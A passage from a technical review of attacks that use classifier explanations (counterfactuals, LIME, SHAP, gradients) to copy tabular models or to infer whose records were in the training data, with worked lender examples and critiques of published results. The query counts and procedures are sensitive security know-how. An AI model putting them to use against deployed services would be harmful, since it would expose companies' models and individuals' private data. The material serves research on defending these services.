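Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how quickly a copy can improve. Their clearest result assumes that the approved region is convex (it has no dents) and has a smooth edge. Each closest counterfactual then gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the region at one point. With enough of these surfaces, the attacker can enclose the region, much as straight fence panels can enclose a round pond. The copy approves everything inside the surfaces, so its only mistakes are in the gaps between them and the region.

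With n counterfactuals from random queries and d features, the expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d − 1))

once n is large. For two features the error is proportional to 1/n², so doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts it to a quarter. For the ten features that they used from HELOC, halving the error takes about 23 times as many counterfactuals, and for 21 features it takes about 1,000 times as many.

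The formula underestimates how well attacks work in practice. On the Adult and HELOC datasets, the measured error fell faster than the formula predicts. The formula also covers error over all possible inputs, while real applicants occupy only a small part of that space.

A second result covers neural networks with ReLU units, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces and need not be convex. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One closest counterfactual in a cell is then enough to draw the boundary there, so the attacker succeeds after getting at least one in every such cell. The probability of this is at least

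1 − k(1 − v)^n

where k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of those cells receives the counterfactuals of some part of the input space, and v is the size of the smallest such part. Suppose the boundary crosses 50 cells and the smallest part is 1% of the space. After 400 random queries the formula guarantees only a 10% chance of success, but after 1,000 it guarantees 99.8%. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and leaves a smaller share of the space for each, so it takes more queries to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta give no exact way to find k and v for a real model, so a company can't use the formula to set a safe query limit.

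They also found that models were easier to copy when their output changed gradually as the input changed. Developers often encourage this because such models tend to do better on new data, so a standard way of improving a model may also make it easier to copy.

The experiments cover a narrow range of models. The datasets are tables with at most a few dozen columns, the neural networks have a handful of small layers, and the classifiers are all binary. The researchers also trained the target models themselves and took most of the attacker's queries from the same datasets. High fidelity on ten columns of HELOC is weak evidence that the attack would work on a model with hundreds of inputs, particularly since the first formula predicts slower progress as the number of features grows.

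### When the counterfactual isn't the closest one

Real services often can't return the closest counterfactual. The search may be approximate, or the service may exclude changes that a person can't make, such as becoming younger. For example, if the lender treats savings as fixed, the applicant at (2, 1) receives (4.5, 1). The line between these points runs along the income axis, so an attacker who took (4.5, 1) for the closest counterfactual would wrongly conclude that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 4.5, regardless of savings.

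Attacks that train a surrogate depend less on counterfactuals being close to the decision boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta tried six ways of generating counterfactuals on HELOC, most of which often produced counterfactuals well inside the approved region. With 200 queries, clamping reached 95% or 96% fidelity on real records for five of the methods. It reached only 82% for the sixth, C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate realistic people. On random inputs with C-CHVAE, clamping reached 78% fidelity, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

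Counterfactuals that are not the closest can even help the attacker. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, repeated the 2020 attack and DualCF against decision trees and random forests (collections of trees). They ran each attack once with DiCE and once with software that always finds the closest counterfactual. The copies were usually more faithful with DiCE. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the variety of DiCE's counterfactuals, which are more spread out and don't all lie next to the boundary.

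This seems to contradict the argument that points on the boundary are the most informative, but ordinary training uses only part of the information in a closest counterfactual. It uses the fact that the model gives this point a different answer from the original input, but not the fact that no point nearer to the input gets that answer. An attacker has to use both facts to benefit from exactness. Khouna and colleagues designed another attack that does so and recovers trees exactly.

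Their tests also qualify the finding that the target's architecture doesn't matter. A decision tree was easier to copy with another tree than with a neural network, because trees draw boundaries parallel to the axes. Knowing the target's detailed settings gave no further advantage. For random forests trained on five columns of COMPAS, both older attacks reached 98% to 100% fidelity with 3,000 queries, so DualCF had little room to improve on them with that many queries.

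### Copying from a fixed set of explanations

Recent work has focused on attackers with little data. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* that a neural network trained with the clamping loss can overfit when examples are scarce, fitting them too closely and doing badly on others. They instead build a prototype for each class, a kind of average of that class's examples and the counterfactuals. The copy assigns a new input to the class of the nearer prototype. Each counterfactual influences both prototypes, so it counts as weak evidence about both classes rather than as a typical approved applicant.

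They report fidelities of 93% to 94% on four datasets with 300 queries, compared with 87% to 90% for clamping, but there are reasons to distrust the comparison. The results for the 2020 method at 500 queries, including the spread between runs, are identical to those Dissanayake and Dutta published for 400 queries against a different type of model. For both older methods, the reported fidelity also drops by exactly two points for every hundred fewer queries on all four datasets. Real experiments rarely produce such regular numbers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

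*RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) develops the prototype method and questions whether an attacker can locate the boundary at all with few queries and explanations only for refusals. Several different boundaries can fit everything the attacker has seen, and counterfactuals don't show which is right because they often overshoot the boundary by an unknown amount. *RECAST* therefore aims only to match the target's decisions. The same objection applies to the proofs about closest counterfactuals, which hold only if the service actually returns the closest ones.

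RECAST builds its copy from a fixed collection of decisions and counterfactuals, without sending any queries. Its developers present it as a tool for auditors, who could use the copy to check, without a lender's cooperation, whether the lender treats men and women differently. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could also pool the explanations they have received to estimate their chances before applying, which matters when a refused application lowers a credit score. A company that makes its explanations useless for copying would therefore also obstruct some of the people explanations are supposed to help.

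## Exact recovery of linear classifiers and decision trees

A surrogate trained on counterfactuals may match the target on 99% of test inputs, but the attacker doesn't know where the remaining mistakes are. Even a surrogate with a perfect test score can be wrong on other inputs. If the surrogate and the target disagree on one input in 3,000, a random test of 3,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of finding no disagreement.

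A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every input, even for people unlike anyone in the test data. The copy can be a different type of model. For example, a single decision tree can be equivalent to a forest of 100 trees. Testing cannot establish this agreement, so researchers rely on proofs, which assume a particular type of model and an exact definition of what the service returns. Recent proofs cover linear classifiers and models built from decision trees.

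### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the step from an input to its closest counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the classifier's weights. The lender's step from (2, 1) to (4, 2) is (2, 1), the same as the weights. From (0, 0) the step is (4, 2), which is twice as long but in the same direction. The returned point lies on the boundary, so applying the weights to it gives the threshold.

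*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such counterfactual is enough for any number of features. The result also covers logistic regression, since turning the score into a probability doesn't move the boundary. Otto and colleagues note that banks often favour linear models because financial regulators emphasise explainability.

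Otto and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who showed that an attacker can recover a linear classifier's weights to any desired accuracy from its decisions alone, without explanations. Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires roughly the same number of extra queries. For linear models, a counterfactual therefore only reduces the number of queries needed and turns a very close copy into an exact one.

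### How the distance measure matters

How much one answer reveals depends on how "closest" is measured. The table shows the lender's answer to the applicant at (2, 1) under three common distance measures.

| What the service minimises | Counterfactual | Step | What the step reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | Income counts twice as much as savings |
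| Sum of the changes | (4.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | Income counts at least as much as savings |
| Largest single change | (3.67, 2.67) | (1.67, 1.67) | Neither weight is negative |

The difference comes from the shape of the set of points at a given distance from the applicant. For straight-line distance, that set is a circle, so the point where it touches the boundary fixes the boundary's direction. If distance is the sum of the changes, the set is a diamond, which can touch the boundary at a corner. Many lines can pass through that corner without entering the diamond, so the caller can't tell which is the real boundary. If distance is the largest single change, the set is a square, which has the same problem. Mathematicians call the straight-line measure differentiable and the other two non-differentiable.

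With a non-differentiable measure, the attacker needs several points on the boundary. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with p features, unless the first query falls exactly on the boundary. Sometimes fewer are enough. For example, if the lender minimises the sum of the changes, an applicant at (0, 0) receives (5, 0), and the line through that point and (4.5, 1) is the lender's boundary.

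They conclude that companies can protect linear models better by using non-differentiable measures. The benefit is small against a caller who can query the model freely, because a program can send 21 requests almost as easily as one. It is larger when the attacker has only one explanation, such as a refusal letter written to somebody else. Minimising the sum of the changes also suits many applicants, because there is always an optimal answer that changes only one feature.

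The paper also works out what an attacker can learn from answers to questions they didn't choose. Suppose the lender has refused (2, 1) and approved (6, 3). Any linear rule that fits both decisions must also refuse (0, 0), which lies on the same line but further from the approved applicant, so the attacker knows that decision without asking. Otto and colleagues give efficient methods for calculating every decision that a set of past answers determines. A single counterfactual based on straight-line distance determines all decisions, while counterfactuals based on the other two measures leave some regions undecided.

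### Robust counterfactuals

If an applicant reaches (4, 2), a small fall in savings would lead to another refusal. A robust counterfactual avoids this because it is the closest point that would still get the new decision after any change up to a fixed size. If the lender wants a straight-line margin of √5, or about 2.24, the applicant at (2, 1) receives the counterfactual (6, 3), and everyone within that distance of (6, 3) qualifies.

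The step is now (4, 2), which still points along the weights. A caller who knows the margin's size can subtract it to reach the boundary at (4, 2). Otto and colleagues find that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries. Under straight-line distance, the attacker needs one robust counterfactual and one "factual" query, which returns only a decision. Under the other distance measures, the attacker needs p + 1 of each.

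They describe this as an extra layer of privacy, but that privacy depends on counting the decision as a separate query, and an explanation interface returns the decision and the explanation together. The analysis also assumes that the caller knows the margin. If the lender kept the margin secret, the caller would be less sure of the threshold, but under straight-line distance the step would still reveal the weights.

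The proofs for linear models assume that every feature can take any value and that the service is free to change all of them. Neither assumption holds for real application forms. A column that records whether the applicant owns a home has only two possible values, so the change the service suggests can't be proportional to the weights. Otto and colleagues leave such data, and features that a person can't change, to future work.

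### Dividing up a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether income is above 4. Each test splits the possible applicants at one value, so the tree divides them into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, but its decision regions still consist of boxes. An attacker who knows the boundaries of each box and the decision it gets has an exact copy of the model.

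Khouna and colleagues designed an attack that finds the boxes by repeatedly dividing the space. It needs a service that takes an input and a box around it, then returns the nearest input inside that box with a different decision, or reports that there is none.

In the paper's illustration, two features each run from 0 to 1. The attacker starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), with the whole square as the box, and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a cut at 0.4, and the attacker divides the square there. A query in the upper part reveals another cut, at 0.7 on the first feature. The attacker keeps dividing each part until the service replies that it contains no counterfactual.

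The copy is exact because the reply "no counterfactual here" shows that every input in the box gets the same decision, whereas an ordinary reply gives the decision for only one input. Once the attacker has this reply for every part of the space, they have nothing left to test. An attacker who runs out of queries earlier still has a usable copy, because the method gives each unfinished part a provisional decision.

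### Comparing the attacker with someone who knows the tree

The number of queries depends on how complicated the tree is, so a raw count is a poor measure of the attack's efficiency. Khouna and colleagues use competitive analysis, a method borrowed from research on robots that map unknown buildings. It compares an explorer who has to discover the layout with one who already has the map and only needs to prove that it is right. The competitive ratio is the first explorer's work divided by the second's, for the layout where that ratio is highest.

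In the worst case, the attacker has to treat the space as a full grid. If the model has s₁ cuts on the first feature, s₂ on the second and so on up to feature m, the attack takes at most

2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (s_m + 1) − 1

queries. The product is the number of boxes in the grid. The attacker needs one query to confirm each box, and one fewer than that to find all the divisions between them.

An attacker can waste queries by dividing people on a feature that matters for only some of them. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with low savings and uses income to decide whether the others get a loan or a manual review. This tree has two cuts and three boxes. If the attacker's first query reveals the income cut, the attacker divides everyone by income, including those with low savings, for whom income is irrelevant. The attacker then has to find the savings cut twice, once on each side, and uses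 seven queries in all.

The paper puts the minimum for this tree at five queries, two to reveal the cuts and three to confirm the boxes, for a ratio of 7/5. In slides from October 2025, Khouna and colleagues use a lower minimum, which would be three queries here. The lower figure makes sense because someone who already knows the tree only has to confirm its boxes. It also makes the attack look less efficient.

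The worst-case number of queries grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten cuts on each of two features could require 241 queries, and ten cuts on each of five features could require 322,101. A tree that used each of those 50 cuts only once would have 51 boxes. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that works purely by dividing the space can guarantee a better ratio, wherever it places its queries, though a different kind of attack might.

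### Query counts in practice

Extracting the models in the experiments took far fewer queries than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues trained 40 decision trees of various depths on each of five public datasets and compared their attack with three older ones. Their attack produced the most faithful copies at any given number of queries.

PathFinding, from 2016, is the only older attack that could also produce exact copies, and it usually needed orders of magnitude more queries. It needs the service to identify which leaf, or end node, of the tree each input reaches, and doesn't use counterfactuals. Because the two attacks rely on different kinds of disclosure, the difference in query counts doesn't measure how much extra information counterfactuals leak.

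Random forests gave the most striking results. The table shows averages over five runs on COMPAS. A node is either a question or a final answer in one of the trees.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 130 |

The older attacks that train a surrogate used 3,000 queries on the same forests, but Khouna and colleagues fixed that number in advance, so those attacks might have done nearly as well with fewer. They still would not have proved that their copies were exact.

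Large forests were easy to copy in these experiments because their trees repeat one another. The number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling a forest's size required only about 30% more queries. But the forest experiments used only COMPAS, whose five columns limit how many new boxes extra trees can add. On the two datasets with more than 40 columns, the advantage over PathFinding was smaller for large trees. The figure of 130 queries is therefore a poor guide to how many queries a forest with hundreds of variables would need.

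A company can't count on noticing an attack that needs so few queries. Oksuz and colleagues point out that defences based only on detecting heavy traffic become less convincing as the number of queries required falls.

### What real services return

The attack on trees assumes that the caller can choose the box in which the service looks for a counterfactual, which *Cutpurse* says deployed explanation interfaces rarely allow. An ordinary service returns a counterfactual from anywhere in the input space, so the caller is never told that a particular box contains none, and the proof no longer applies. Popular software may also handle such requests poorly. When Khouna and colleagues confined DiCE to part of the input space, it frequently failed to return a valid counterfactual.

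Still, something similar could have legitimate uses, such as letting an applicant rule out changes that are impossible or too expensive. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents OCEAN, a generator that finds the closest counterfactual within such limits. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN in their main experiments. A lender that let callers set their own upper and lower limits for every feature would offer much of what the attack needs.

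The proofs also require accurate counterfactuals. Computing these is NP-hard for groups of trees, such as forests, according to the survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), so no known method solves every case quickly. Many generators therefore use heuristics, which look for a good answer without guaranteeing the best one.

For a linear model, a heuristic counterfactual can lead the attacker to the wrong rule, just as treating savings as fixed did in the lender example. Otto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case. Heuristic counterfactuals still don't keep the model secret, because Lowd and Meek's method uses only the model's decisions.

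The attack on trees tolerates more error because it needs only a counterfactual that lies right at a boundary, not the closest one in the box. Khouna and colleagues repeated their experiments with a simple heuristic that finds any input with a different decision and then moves it back towards the original until it reaches a boundary. The attack still copied every forest exactly, with almost the same number of queries. For the smallest forests, the average rose from 73.6 to 74.2. These counts evidently leave out the heuristic's own evaluations, which can exceed 1,000 for a single answer. An attacker who had to run those evaluations through the service's ordinary predictions would need many more requests.

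A false "none" does more damage. On the Adult data, the heuristic sometimes missed a counterfactual that existed, so the attacker assigned a single decision to a whole box that should have had two. The copies came close to perfect fidelity but were not exact, and the attacker could not have learned this from the service's answers. Khouna and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search could fix this, but without a guarantee that the search is complete, the attacker is back to a very good copy with unknown mistakes.

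Better counterfactual generators would bring real services closer to these assumptions. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) describes existing methods for forests as either heuristics without guarantees or exact methods too slow for interactive use. Its own method uses the fact that the closest counterfactual always lies on the nearest box with a different decision. Exact answers would help applicants, because a heuristic may greatly overstate how much they need to save or earn, but they would also give an attacker more reliable information about where the model's decision changes.

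## Testing whether LIME and SHAP explanations help an attacker

A raw gradient or an exact counterfactual gives an attacker a fact about the target model. LIME and SHAP scores are harder to turn into such facts, but they are among the most widely used explanations. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) reported that these scores help an attacker copy simple models with few queries. A later study examined the attack's components and found that it could work just as well without the scores.

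### The Autolycus attack

Autolycus targets models simple enough for a person to inspect, which a company may still want to keep secret. Besides logistic regression and decision trees, these include naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence from each feature separately, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a record based on the most similar training records. The attacker knows the type of model and starts with a few realistic records. LIME or SHAP explanations serve only to guide the choice of further queries, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's decisions alone.

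The copies reportedly matched the original models closely. For a logistic regression that classified breast tumours, the surrogate reached 99.2% fidelity after 100 queries with SHAP. On the Adult census data, 1,000 queries produced 99.8% fidelity for a logistic regression and 93.7% for a decision tree. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, ten queries were enough to match a tree on every test record, but the test set held only about 22 flowers. The attack did not work on images, where a single pixel means little, and it missed some branches of complicated trees.

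Oksuz and colleagues compared these query counts with published figures for older attacks. An equation-solving attack needed 1,485 queries for the Adult logistic regression, and PathFinding, the 2016 attack on trees, needed 18,323 for the Adult tree. But the older attacks produced perfect scores, so the tree comparison is between a 93.7% copy and a complete one. There was no published figure for the breast cancer model, so they estimated one from other datasets and concluded that Autolycus needed 6.4 times fewer queries. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues accept that no such ratio can be established.

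The paper's other baseline was a surrogate trained on the starting records alone, with no queries. None of these comparisons included the same attack with the same number of queries but no explanations, so they can't measure marginal leakage.

### What LIME adds to a ranking

*Cutpurse*, a study by Magara and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, supplies the missing comparison by separating two things that Autolycus takes from an explanation. Both LIME and SHAP rank features by their influence on the decision, which helps the attacker choose which feature to change in the next query. LIME also reports a range of values for each numerical feature, and the attacker can use the ends of that range to choose a new value.

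LIME sets these ranges before it queries the model. According to its documentation, it divides each numerical feature by default into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the records in a background dataset. Suppose the lender supplies a file of past applicants whose incomes divide into quartiles at 3, 4 and 5. The refused applicant at (2, 1) then sees "income of 3 or less" with a negative weight beside it.

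The lender doesn't change its answer at 3, although the Autolycus paper calls such edges "decision boundaries". An applicant with savings of 1, for example, needs an income of 4.5. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also notes that the background data need not be the model's training data.

The weight beside the range does depend on the model. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's weights converge to as the number of altered copies grows. In the simplest case, where LIME counts all the copies equally and uses four ranges, the weight for income is

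4/3 × (average score in the applicant's income range − average score overall)

If the copies have an average income of 2 in the lowest range and 4 overall, the lender's rule gives a weight of 4/3 × 2 × (2 − 4), or about −5.3. If the lender halved the importance of income, the weight would shrink to about −2.7, but the edge would stay at 3.

### Testing the ranking and the edges separately

Magara and colleagues used six public datasets. Four contain numerical features: crop recommendations based on soil and climate, handwritten digits recorded with a pen, breast cancer data and the Adult census data. The other two, on nursery school applications and mushrooms, have only categorical features. They attacked five types of model on each dataset, the four already mentioned and random forests, for a total of 30 combinations. The budget was 100 queries for the breast cancer data and 1,000 for the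 rest.

For each combination, they split the data in ten different ways and trained a new target each time. The versions of the attack they compared used the same starting records and random choices, so they differed only in the part being tested. They also averaged the results over all the surrogates they trained. By their account, the Autolycus paper trained many surrogates for each attack and reported only the one that agreed best with the target on the test data, which makes an attack look better than it usually is.

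The rerun produced much less faithful copies than those reported in the original paper. With LIME, Autolycus averaged 62.6% fidelity on the breast cancer logistic regression and 79.5% on the Adult one. The original figures of 99.2% and 99.8% came from SHAP and more starting records, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, the 100-query result is clearly not typical of the attack's results.

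Magara and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the top-ranked features with random ones, which should have lowered fidelity if the ranking were useful. With SHAP, fidelity was on average 0.16 percentage points lower with the ranked features than with the random ones (95% interval for the difference, −1.77 to +1.35). With LIME, it was 0.64 points lower (−2.53 to +1.18).

The near-zero average hides large effects in both directions. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking added 9.8 points for decision trees and 6.9 for random forests, but took away 11.2 for logistic regression. The study found no rule for predicting which models a ranking will help an attacker copy. One possible reason for the losses is that an attacker who follows a ranking keeps returning to the same few features. In the original paper, a version of Autolycus that changed only the top-ranked feature never exceeded 77%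 fidelity on the Adult logistic regression.

LIME's edges did help. Both versions changed the same features, but one took the new values from the edges and the other moved a fixed step from the current value. The edges added 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. They added 15 to 41 points on the crop data, depending on the model. On the pen digits, they added 8 to 19 points for three of the models and close to nothing for the other two.

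The fixed step was a weak alternative, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of jumping to quartile edges. It moved every feature by one unit, whether that feature was acidity on a scale from 0 to 14 or humidity on a scale up to 100. A jump to a quartile edge accounts for the feature's scale, so it spreads the queries over more of the input space. That advantage disappears for categories. If software numbers mushroom odours in alphabetical order, the "median odour" is meaningless. Most of the gains on the two categorical datasets were small or negative.

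### Replacing the service's edges

LIME's edges are quartiles of the applicants' data, so an attacker with some similar records can calculate them without querying the service. A company that saw only this last test might therefore overestimate how much the edges leak about its model.

Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. They ran the attack once with edges from the service's training data and once with edges from the attacker's own records, keeping everything else the same. The service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.01. The attacker's edges came from a tenth of the dataset, but far less was often enough. The table shows how many points of fidelity each set of edges added for some of the models.

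| Target model | Service's edges | Attacker's edges | Attacker's edges from one record per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | +40.9 | +41.9 | +40.7 |
| Crops, decision tree | +38.0 | +36.8 | +38.2 |
| Pen digits, logistic regression | +18.6 | +20.1 | +12.9 |
| Pen digits, decision tree | +10.1 | +13.5 | +9.3 |
| Breast tumours, naive Bayes | +11.2 | +11.9 | +6.0 |

One record per class gives only 17 records for the 17 crops, so the quartiles are rough, but the attack evidently doesn't need precise ones. In the original paper, Oksuz and colleagues likewise found that adding random noise to LIME's edges as a defence made the copies slightly more faithful, which they attributed to more varied queries. If the exact position of the edges had revealed something about the model, the noise should have made the copies less faithful.

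LIME also offers a setting that places the edges where they best separate the classes. These edges depend on both the labels and the applicants, so they could in principle reveal more. But in the seven combinations that *Cutpurse* reports, an attacker who built similar edges from a handful of the target's decisions did about as well as one who received the service's edges. The attacker with the service's edges did between 2.7 points worse and 3.7 points better.

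The final check removed the explanations altogether. The table gives the average fidelity over all 30 combinations.

| What guides the queries | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 68.8% |
| LIME's ranking, no edges | 69.6% |
| LIME's ranking and edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | 76.8% |

The last version never requests an explanation, yet it matches the full Autolycus attack, so Autolycus doesn't need the explanations it uses. If removing an explanation from an attack lowers its fidelity, that alone doesn't show a leak, because the attacker may be able to replace what was removed.

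### Why withholding the edges protects little

An obvious precaution is to return LIME's weights without the ranges. On the crop data, this reduced the original attack's fidelity from 80.4% to 39.5% for logistic regression and from 77.6% to 39.7% for decision trees.

The protection lasts only until the attacker calculates the edges. On the four datasets with numerical features, calculating them raised fidelity by an average of 10.5 points over the attack on the protected service. Magara and colleagues then built a stronger attack, also called Cutpurse, which chooses its queries better and doesn't use explanations. It beat Autolycus by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges and by 7.0 points when it supplied them. The team points out that these last two figures measure the strength of the new attack and provide no further evidence about what explanations disclose.

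The new attack did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus on average on the two categorical datasets, and with only 100 queries it could fall behind even where it led with more queries. But a company can't rely on an attacker choosing the weaker method. Honest applicants would also lose the most readable part of the explanation, since "income of 3 or less" is more informative than "income".

### Where the service's explanations may still matter

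The substitution works because the attacker has records that resemble the service's. Magara and colleagues tested what happens when those records cover only some of the classes. The service's edges had an average advantage of 1.18 points when the records covered 11 of the 17 crops or 7 of the 10 digits. The advantage grew to 5.41 points, and appeared in all eight combinations tested, when they covered only 6 crops or 4 digits. Similarly, an attacker who had seen only the lender's low-income applicants would have little idea where the upper quartiles of income lie.

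Even these attackers did 20.4 points better with their own edges than with none. Their main handicap was the lack of varied records to start from, which alone lost them about 20 points. The service's edges gave them information about the population rather than the model's decision rule. A company that wants to keep its customer data confidential might still object to publishing the quartiles.

The study has other limits. The attacker always trained a surrogate of the same type as the target, and the service returned probabilities with its decisions. The study tested only the default versions of LIME and SHAP, on five types of model for tabular data, none of which were neural networks. The breast cancer results come from only 85 test records, so one disagreement changes fidelity by more than a percentage point.

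The most important limit is that Autolycus uses only the order of the features and discards the size of the scores, which also contains information about the model. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model LIME's weights are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that LIME gives features the model ignores a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. The test of rankings therefore doesn't show what an attack that used all of this information could achieve.

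Other researchers have trained the surrogate to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its decisions. In their review, Oksuz and colleagues single out DTMEA, an attack on image classifiers, because the same design was tested with and without explanations. Adding explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, but by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Explanations seem to have made a real difference to this attack, at least on the harder images.

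*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked items. Its surrogate learns to rank the parts of a graph in the same order of importance as the target does. The review reports a gain of 11.59 points in fidelity on one dataset over an attack that used only predictions. Results differed for other models and explanation methods. The paper's attack also uses the explanations to generate extra training examples without further queries, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples, which an attacker might be able to produce without explanations.

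## Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference harms the people whose records a company used to train its model, while copying the model mainly harms the company. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, for example, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

In 2008, geneticists worked out whose DNA was in pooled genetic data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) mentions this case and was the first extensive study of whether explanations expose training records in a similar way.

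### Why training records stand out

Overfitting widens the gap between a model's error on its training records and its error on new ones, and Allana and colleagues name it as a main cause of membership inference. Shokri and colleagues trained one model to predict which procedure hospital patients in Texas had undergone. It was correct for 98% of the training records and 52% of new ones.

In the gap attack, an attacker guesses "member" whenever that model gives the right answer and "non-member" otherwise. These guesses are correct for 98% of members and 48% of non-members, or 73% overall if the two groups are equally large. The attacker needs the true answer for each record but no explanation, so any attack that uses explanations should at least beat this one. Against a model that is equally accurate on both groups, the gap attack does no better than chance.

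Training also pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples. Records outside the training data had no influence on the boundary, so they are more likely to fall close to it. Most attacks that use explanations try to measure a record's distance from the boundary, or something that changes with that distance.

### The variance of a gradient explanation

Shokri and colleagues tried to infer this distance from the input gradient. Many classifiers turn a score into a probability, which changes quickly near the boundary and hardly at all far from it. If the lender used logistic regression with weights of 2 and 1, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval would receive a gradient of (0.5, 0.25), and one with a 98% chance would receive about (0.04, 0.02). The second applicant is further from the boundary and so more likely to have been in the training data.

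The attack summarises each gradient by its variance, calculated here as the sum of the squared differences between the entries and their average. The variance is about 0.031 for the first applicant and 0.0002 for the second. The attack guesses "member" when the variance is low. Adding up the absolute values of the entries worked equally well, so the attack depends on the gradient's overall size.

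To decide how low a value must be to indicate that a record was in the training data, an attacker can train shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can see which values separate those records from the rest. A shadow model only has to respond to its own training records as the target responds to its own; it doesn't have to reproduce the target's answers, as a surrogate does. Thresholds from three shadow models worked nearly as well as the best possible threshold, although the attacker in this test also knew the target's architecture and training settings.

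The attack worked on two of the six datasets. Purchase records what shoppers bought, and Texas contains the hospital stays.

| Data | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient variance beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
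| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult | 14 | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models hardly overfitted, and even attacks that used the model's error failed on them. The image models overfitted heavily, but gradient variance differed so much between images that it hid the effect of membership. Overfitting was therefore necessary for the attack in these tests but not sufficient.

The relation between gradient size and membership also depends on the number of features. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no relation with up to about 100 features. One appeared in the thousands, then weakened as the networks began to fail even on their training data. Records are relatively isolated when there are thousands of features, but with few features they are packed so closely that a boundary can't easily move away from one without also moving away from others.

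Even where gradients revealed who was in the training data, they added nothing to what the model's other outputs revealed. An attack that combined the explanation, the prediction and the model's error did only as well as the strongest of the three alone. Gradients are a more serious leak when a service returns them with only a decision, because the caller then has no probability to use instead.

Neither LIME nor SmoothGrad beat random guessing. Both methods run the model on altered copies of the input, and these can be quite unlike real records. Shokri and colleagues suspect that training has little effect on how a model treats such inputs, and that explanations based on them therefore contain little information about who was in the training data. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, because an accurate explanation of an overfitted model should reflect what the model has memorised.

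The evidence on LIME was thin. LIME is slow, so it was tested only on Purchase and Texas, with models trained on 1,000 records. The attack using LIME failed on Purchase, but so did the gradient attack in this smaller test, so the failure may have been due more to the test setup than to LIME.

### The distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual gives a more direct estimate of the distance to the boundary. The lender's applicant at (2, 1) receives the counterfactual (4, 2), which is about 2.24 away. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) used this distance as a sign that a person was in the training data. Their attacker sees one counterfactual per person and doesn't need the model's probability or the correct answer.

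The simplest version of the attack guesses that a person was in the training data if their distance from the decision boundary is large. But some people are far from the boundary whether or not the lender trained on them, so a second version compares that distance with the distance in shadow models trained without that person. If the shadow models usually put the applicant about 1.5 away from approval, a distance of 2.24 suggests that the lender trained on the applicant's data.

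They tested both versions with three ways of generating counterfactuals on Adult, HELOC and hospital records of diabetic patients. The second version got the best result, on HELOC with C-CHVAE, the method that generates realistic people. Its AUC there was 0.679, and it caught 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about five times as many as guessing would. On the Adult and diabetes data, every AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

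That best result also required the attacker to reverse the rule and treat small distances as the sign of membership. C-CHVAE uses a neural network trained to imitate the data, and such networks tend to produce records closer to their training examples than to other people's records. Pawelczyk and colleagues think this tendency outweighed the effect of the boundary, so that members received closer counterfactuals. The simple rule that large distances indicate members identified only 0.16% of members at the same false-positive rate, fewer than guessing would.

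They also found that, on artificial data with enough features, the distance could reveal more than the model's error did. This agrees with the earlier finding about gradients. The real datasets had fewer than 50 columns, which may partly explain why the results on them were mostly weak.

### One explanation per record

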